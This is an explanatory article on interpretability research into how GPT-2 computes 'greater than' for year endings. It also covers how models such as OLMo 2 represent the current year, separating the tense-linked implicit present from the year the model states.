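Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small uses the start year in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to predict the next two digits. The model's probabilities jump just after 32 and fall again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the events in the prompts seldom last longer. To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, which replaces a component's contribution along one route and leaves the other routes unchanged, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention affects everything that receives the component's output. For example, path patching can change what MLP 10 adds to the final scores without changing what MLP 11 receives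 from MLP 10. The replacement values came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01.

The researchers worked backward from the output. The last four MLPs, numbered 8 to 11, and one attention head in layer 9 contributed most to the scores directly. But an MLP processes only the vector at its own position, and the 32 is at an earlier one, so attention heads have to carry information about it forward. By patching the routes into the MLPs, the researchers found seven such heads in layers 5 to 9, including the one they had already identified. At the last position of the sentence, these heads attend to the 32, and their outputs raise the score of the token 32 more than that of any other token.

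The MLPs use this start year to favor later ones. According to the logit lens, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of endings above 32, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 endings after 32. MLP 8 works mainly through later MLPs. Replacing its direct contribution to the scores reduced performance by 14%, while replacing its contribution through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. The direct and indirect figures were 28% and 32% for MLP 9, and 56% and 16% for MLP 10.

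As a check, the researchers gave the real start year only to the routes in this circuit and the version ending in 01 to the rest of the network. The model still put 72.7 percentage points more probability on possible end years than on impossible ones, about 89% of the original difference. The reverse arrangement gave the −36.6 points mentioned earlier. A merely damaged network would probably score near zero. We would expect a clearly negative score if the model treated the start year as 01, because it would then favour endings such as 05 and 12, which are impossible for a war that began in 1732. But every replacement year ended in 01, so the experiment did not test whether inserting a year ending in 60 would move the cutoff to 60.

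No single neuron in these MLPs can make the comparison. When the start year is *y*, neuron *n* changes the score of the ending *z* by

*a*ₙ(*y*) · *b*ₙ(*z*),

where *a*ₙ is the neuron's activation and *b*ₙ depends only on fixed weights. A different start year can strengthen, weaken or reverse the pattern *b*ₙ, but can't shift it to later endings. Several neurons together can do this. Suppose one neuron is active for start years after 30 and lowers endings up to 30, and another is active for start years after 60 and lowers endings from 31 to 60. Their sum already has a cutoff that rises with the start year in steps. In MLP 10, the ten most important of 3,072 neurons together produced a rough version of "greater than", and the top hundred or two hundred produced a sharper one.

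The vectors that enter the MLPs lie in order of start year when PCA reduces them to two dimensions, but there is only weak evidence that the MLPs use that order. Removing the dimensions PCA found barely changed performance. Removing the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the difference only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. If the second removal treated the year as a single number, it would have left intact the separate directions of tokens such as 32, and the MLPs could be using those.

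GPT-2 also used this circuit for numbers that aren't years. On prompts such as "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", the circuit recovered 88.9% of performance without the model's other connections. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model used the same components and wrongly predicted numbers above 32. The circuit therefore seems to represent a two-digit number that certain contexts mark as a lower limit, rather than the date 1732. Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the MLPs compare numbers or look up memorised sets of larger ones.

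### Why two-digit tokens made this possible

The logit lens could track this computation because the ending, like the 32, has its own token. The scores of a hundred tokens at one position therefore show the whole comparison. The prompt supplies the 17 both times, so the model never has to represent 1732 as a whole.

The experiment would need a different design for Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits 1732 into 173 and 2. Because it never splits a year into 17 and two more digits, the prompt would have to stop before the end year. If the model began its answer with 173, the next digit would have to be above 2, but if it began with a higher token such as 174, any digit would be valid. The comparison would therefore take place at two positions, and the second step would depend on the token the model had just written. A vocabulary readout might show 173 and 2 along the way, but it would not show whether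 the model had combined them into one year.

Two later studies repeated the GPT-2 analysis with transcoders, which are trained to approximate an MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few learned features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used one for MLP 10, with all 100 start years from 1700 to 1799. It confirmed the role of the head in layer 9 and suggests that a few features in the MLP respond to certain ranges of start years and raise the logits of later endings. Keeping only a handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that level took many more neurons. However, one of the 24 features that varied most raised the logits of all endings about equally and made performance drop sharply. Even the best selection of features performed worse than the original MLP.

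*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. These features were less orderly. One of the most influential favoured endings above about 60 for nearly every start year. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and raised endings between about 10 and 30, and a third responded only to 11. Some features had no obvious role in a comparison, such as one that raised even endings after odd start years.

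The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. But Goodfire selected all of them with a single prompt, whose start year was 1711, so we would expect several to respond to numbers near 11. Goodfire also calculated what each feature adds to the scores but didn't remove any of them, so the study doesn't show how much the model depends on them.

### The present year in a verb

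GPT-2 could copy the start year from the prompt, but a model can act on the current year even when it appears nowhere in the text. van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's current year in two ways. The indirect measure is the implicit present, the year at which the verb after "In [year] there" changes from past to present or future. For the 13 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the implicit present was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The average was 2.71 years for an older method, which looks for the month whose texts a model predicts best. The direct test asks for the current year in ten ways, for example with "Today, the year is", and averages the answers into a stated year.

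The model's implicit present and the year it states when asked arise at different stages of training. OLMo 2 7B already had an implicit present before instruction tuning, and it moved from 2022 to 2024 when the developers switched to a second set of training texts. Direct questions gave no stable answer before instruction tuning. The smaller OLMo 2 1B gave ten answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction tuning, its answers agreed on 2023. When the researchers removed every example with a number of 1,000 or more from the instruction data, the answers still agreed, but on 2021. Instruction tuning therefore seems to teach the model to answer consistently, and the years in the data help determine which year it gives.

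The implicit present seems to depend on a written year. When prompts named an event instead, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the past tense dominated even for events that were still in the future when the training data ended. The models may not have known when these events would happen, but the result provides no evidence of a general sense of the present that works without a date.

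Van Adrichem and colleagues applied DAS to OLMo 2 7B to find out how the tense depends on the year. They hypothesized a chain in which the year determines the tense. They used 20,480 pairs of sentences for training and 1,024 for testing, with years from 1000 to 4000, and kept only sentences for which the model had chosen the right tense. For each layer and token position, they looked for a single direction that would transfer the tense from one sentence to the other. They found one at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22.

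In OLMo 2, the last token of a year contains only its last digit, which doesn't indicate whether the year is past or future. The vector at that token must therefore already contain information from the year's first token.

The researchers compared this result with several controls. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy at three of the layers.

| What they changed | Layer 4 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
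|---|---|---|---|
| A random direction instead of the learned one | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Values from phrases such as "In summary there" | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Values from four-digit numbers in arithmetic problems | 100% | 86% | 35% |
| The sentence in capital letters | 74% | 62% | 39% |

Swapping along a random direction had no effect, since the 14% is the share of test pairs in which both sentences had the same tense anyway. DAS also scored 0% in an untrained copy of the network, but this control is less informative because an untrained network can't choose the right tense to begin with. The phrases without a year require the present tense, but copying values from them into sentences about past years mostly failed to produce it. The learned direction therefore doesn't encode tense for every phrase that determines it.

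Inserting values from numbers that are not years does work, at least in the early layers. The researchers took values from the last number in arithmetic problems such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" and inserted them at the year. All nine numbers lie between 1066 and 2001, so as years they would all be in the past. The control shows that such numbers can make the model choose the past tense, but it doesn't show that a number such as 3120 from an arithmetic problem would make it choose the future tense.

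### Past or future, or the year itself?

The experiment can't tell us whether the direction holds the year. In a chain from year to tense to verb, replacing the year and replacing the tense have the same effect on the verb. Write

*p*(*y*) = *u* · *h*(*y*)

for the position of the year *y* along the direction. If the direction encodes the year, *p* might rise steadily from 1000 to 4000. If it encodes only past or future, *p* should have one value up to the implicit present and another after it. Either way, replacing the value for 1987 with the value for 2040 would turn "was" into "will". van Adrichem and colleagues themselves speak of a "year-type" subspace that encodes the tense attribute of the year.

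The arithmetic results fit a general number scale in early layers, but a model could also classify every four-digit number as past or future before it identifies what the number means. The drop in accuracy in later layers fits both explanations, because in either case the model could separate dates from other numbers in those layers.

The simplest way to distinguish these readings would be to plot *p*(*y*) and see whether it rises steadily or jumps near the implicit present. Even if it rises steadily, the model might use only which side of the threshold a year is on. A further test would be to swap two past years, such as 1850 and 1987, and ask for something that depends on the exact year, like the year that follows. The answer should change if the direction encodes the year and the model uses it for this question, but not if the direction encodes only whether the year is past or future.

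Facts that hold only at certain times, such as who is president, would also give more than two possible outputs. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that help recall such facts. Those heads would be a natural place to check whether a change along the direction affects anything besides the verb.

Another test would use sentences that set their own point of reference. The current-year study gives the example "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there", where 2027 is in the past and the next word should be "were". Researchers could copy the value at 2027 from this sentence into "In 2027 there". If the direction encodes the year, the verb should not change, because the year is the same in both sentences. If it encodes whether the year is past or future, the verb should switch to the past tense. To test for a general number scale, researchers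 could insert numbers from sums, both below and above the implicit present year, as well as numbers with fewer or more digits.

### One present for verbs and another for questions

The tense and the stated year could still depend on one shared value for the present. To look for it, van Adrichem and colleagues zeroed the attention or MLP output at one token, across five neighbouring layers at a time. In the tense task, the largest effects came from early layers at the year and later layers at the end of the prompt, which agrees with the DAS results. For direct questions, the first token of the prompt often had the most influence, even when it was unrelated to time. The other influential positions and layers changed with the wording, so the researchers found no consistent pathway.

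The measure weakens this negative result because it counted any change in the model's preference for the first piece of its answer, such as 202, including changes caused by general damage to the network. The prompts included worked examples to make the model answer with a year, which suggests the researchers tested the base version of OLMo 2 7B. If so, the result is weaker still, because they were looking for the source of an answer that becomes stable only with instruction tuning.

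Attempts to change the stated year and the implicit present give clearer evidence that the two are separate. The researchers put the sentence "The current year is [year]" into the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's text, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250 as the target. In a version of OLMo 2 1B that they had fine-tuned with such a sentence, the stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, but the implicit present matched it in only 1.7%. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The implicit present stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target.

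Prompting often affects a model's stated year and its implicit present differently, and which of the two is easier to change varies between models. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the target year, but its implicit present matched the target in 53.3% of cases. For Gemma 3 4B, the implicit present matched more often than the stated year, at 39.9% compared with 23.1%.

The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on instruction data with all years shifted by the same amount. In separate experiments, they edited the model's weights to change either its answer to "The current year is" or which tense goes with which years. Each table cell shows the stated year followed by the implicit present.

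| Target | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the stated year | Editing the links between years and tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
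| 2058 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Fine-tuning always brought the stated year to within a year of the target. It left the implicit present at 2020 for all four earlier targets, but moved it most or all of the way to the target for 2029, 2041 and 2058. One possible reason is that a model's training data contains few sentences about 2040, so it can easily learn to use the past tense with that year. To treat 2010 as the future, it would have to override what it learned from the many sentences that put 2010 in the past.

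The weight edits show the separation most clearly, since each changed the year it targeted and barely changed the other. If both outputs depended on one stored year, we would expect changing it to affect both. But these edits may not have changed a stored year. The edit to the stated year may have changed only the answer to one kind of prompt. The researchers trained the tense edit on 80% of the years between the old present and the target, along with other past and future years, so it could have changed the tense for many years separately.

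If the implicit present reflects only such links, the model learned which year to state during instruction tuning and learned many associations between years and tenses in earlier training. The stated year and these associations would agree by default because both datasets end at about the same time.

A more direct test for a shared value would use DAS on a model such as Qwen3.5-27B, in which prompting often moves both the stated year and the implicit present. The source prompt could say that it is 1990 and the base prompt that it is 2020. Researchers would train a direction to transfer only the stated year, then make the same swap along that direction while the model chooses between "was" and "will". If the implicit present also moved to 1990, the two outputs would share at least part of their mechanism.
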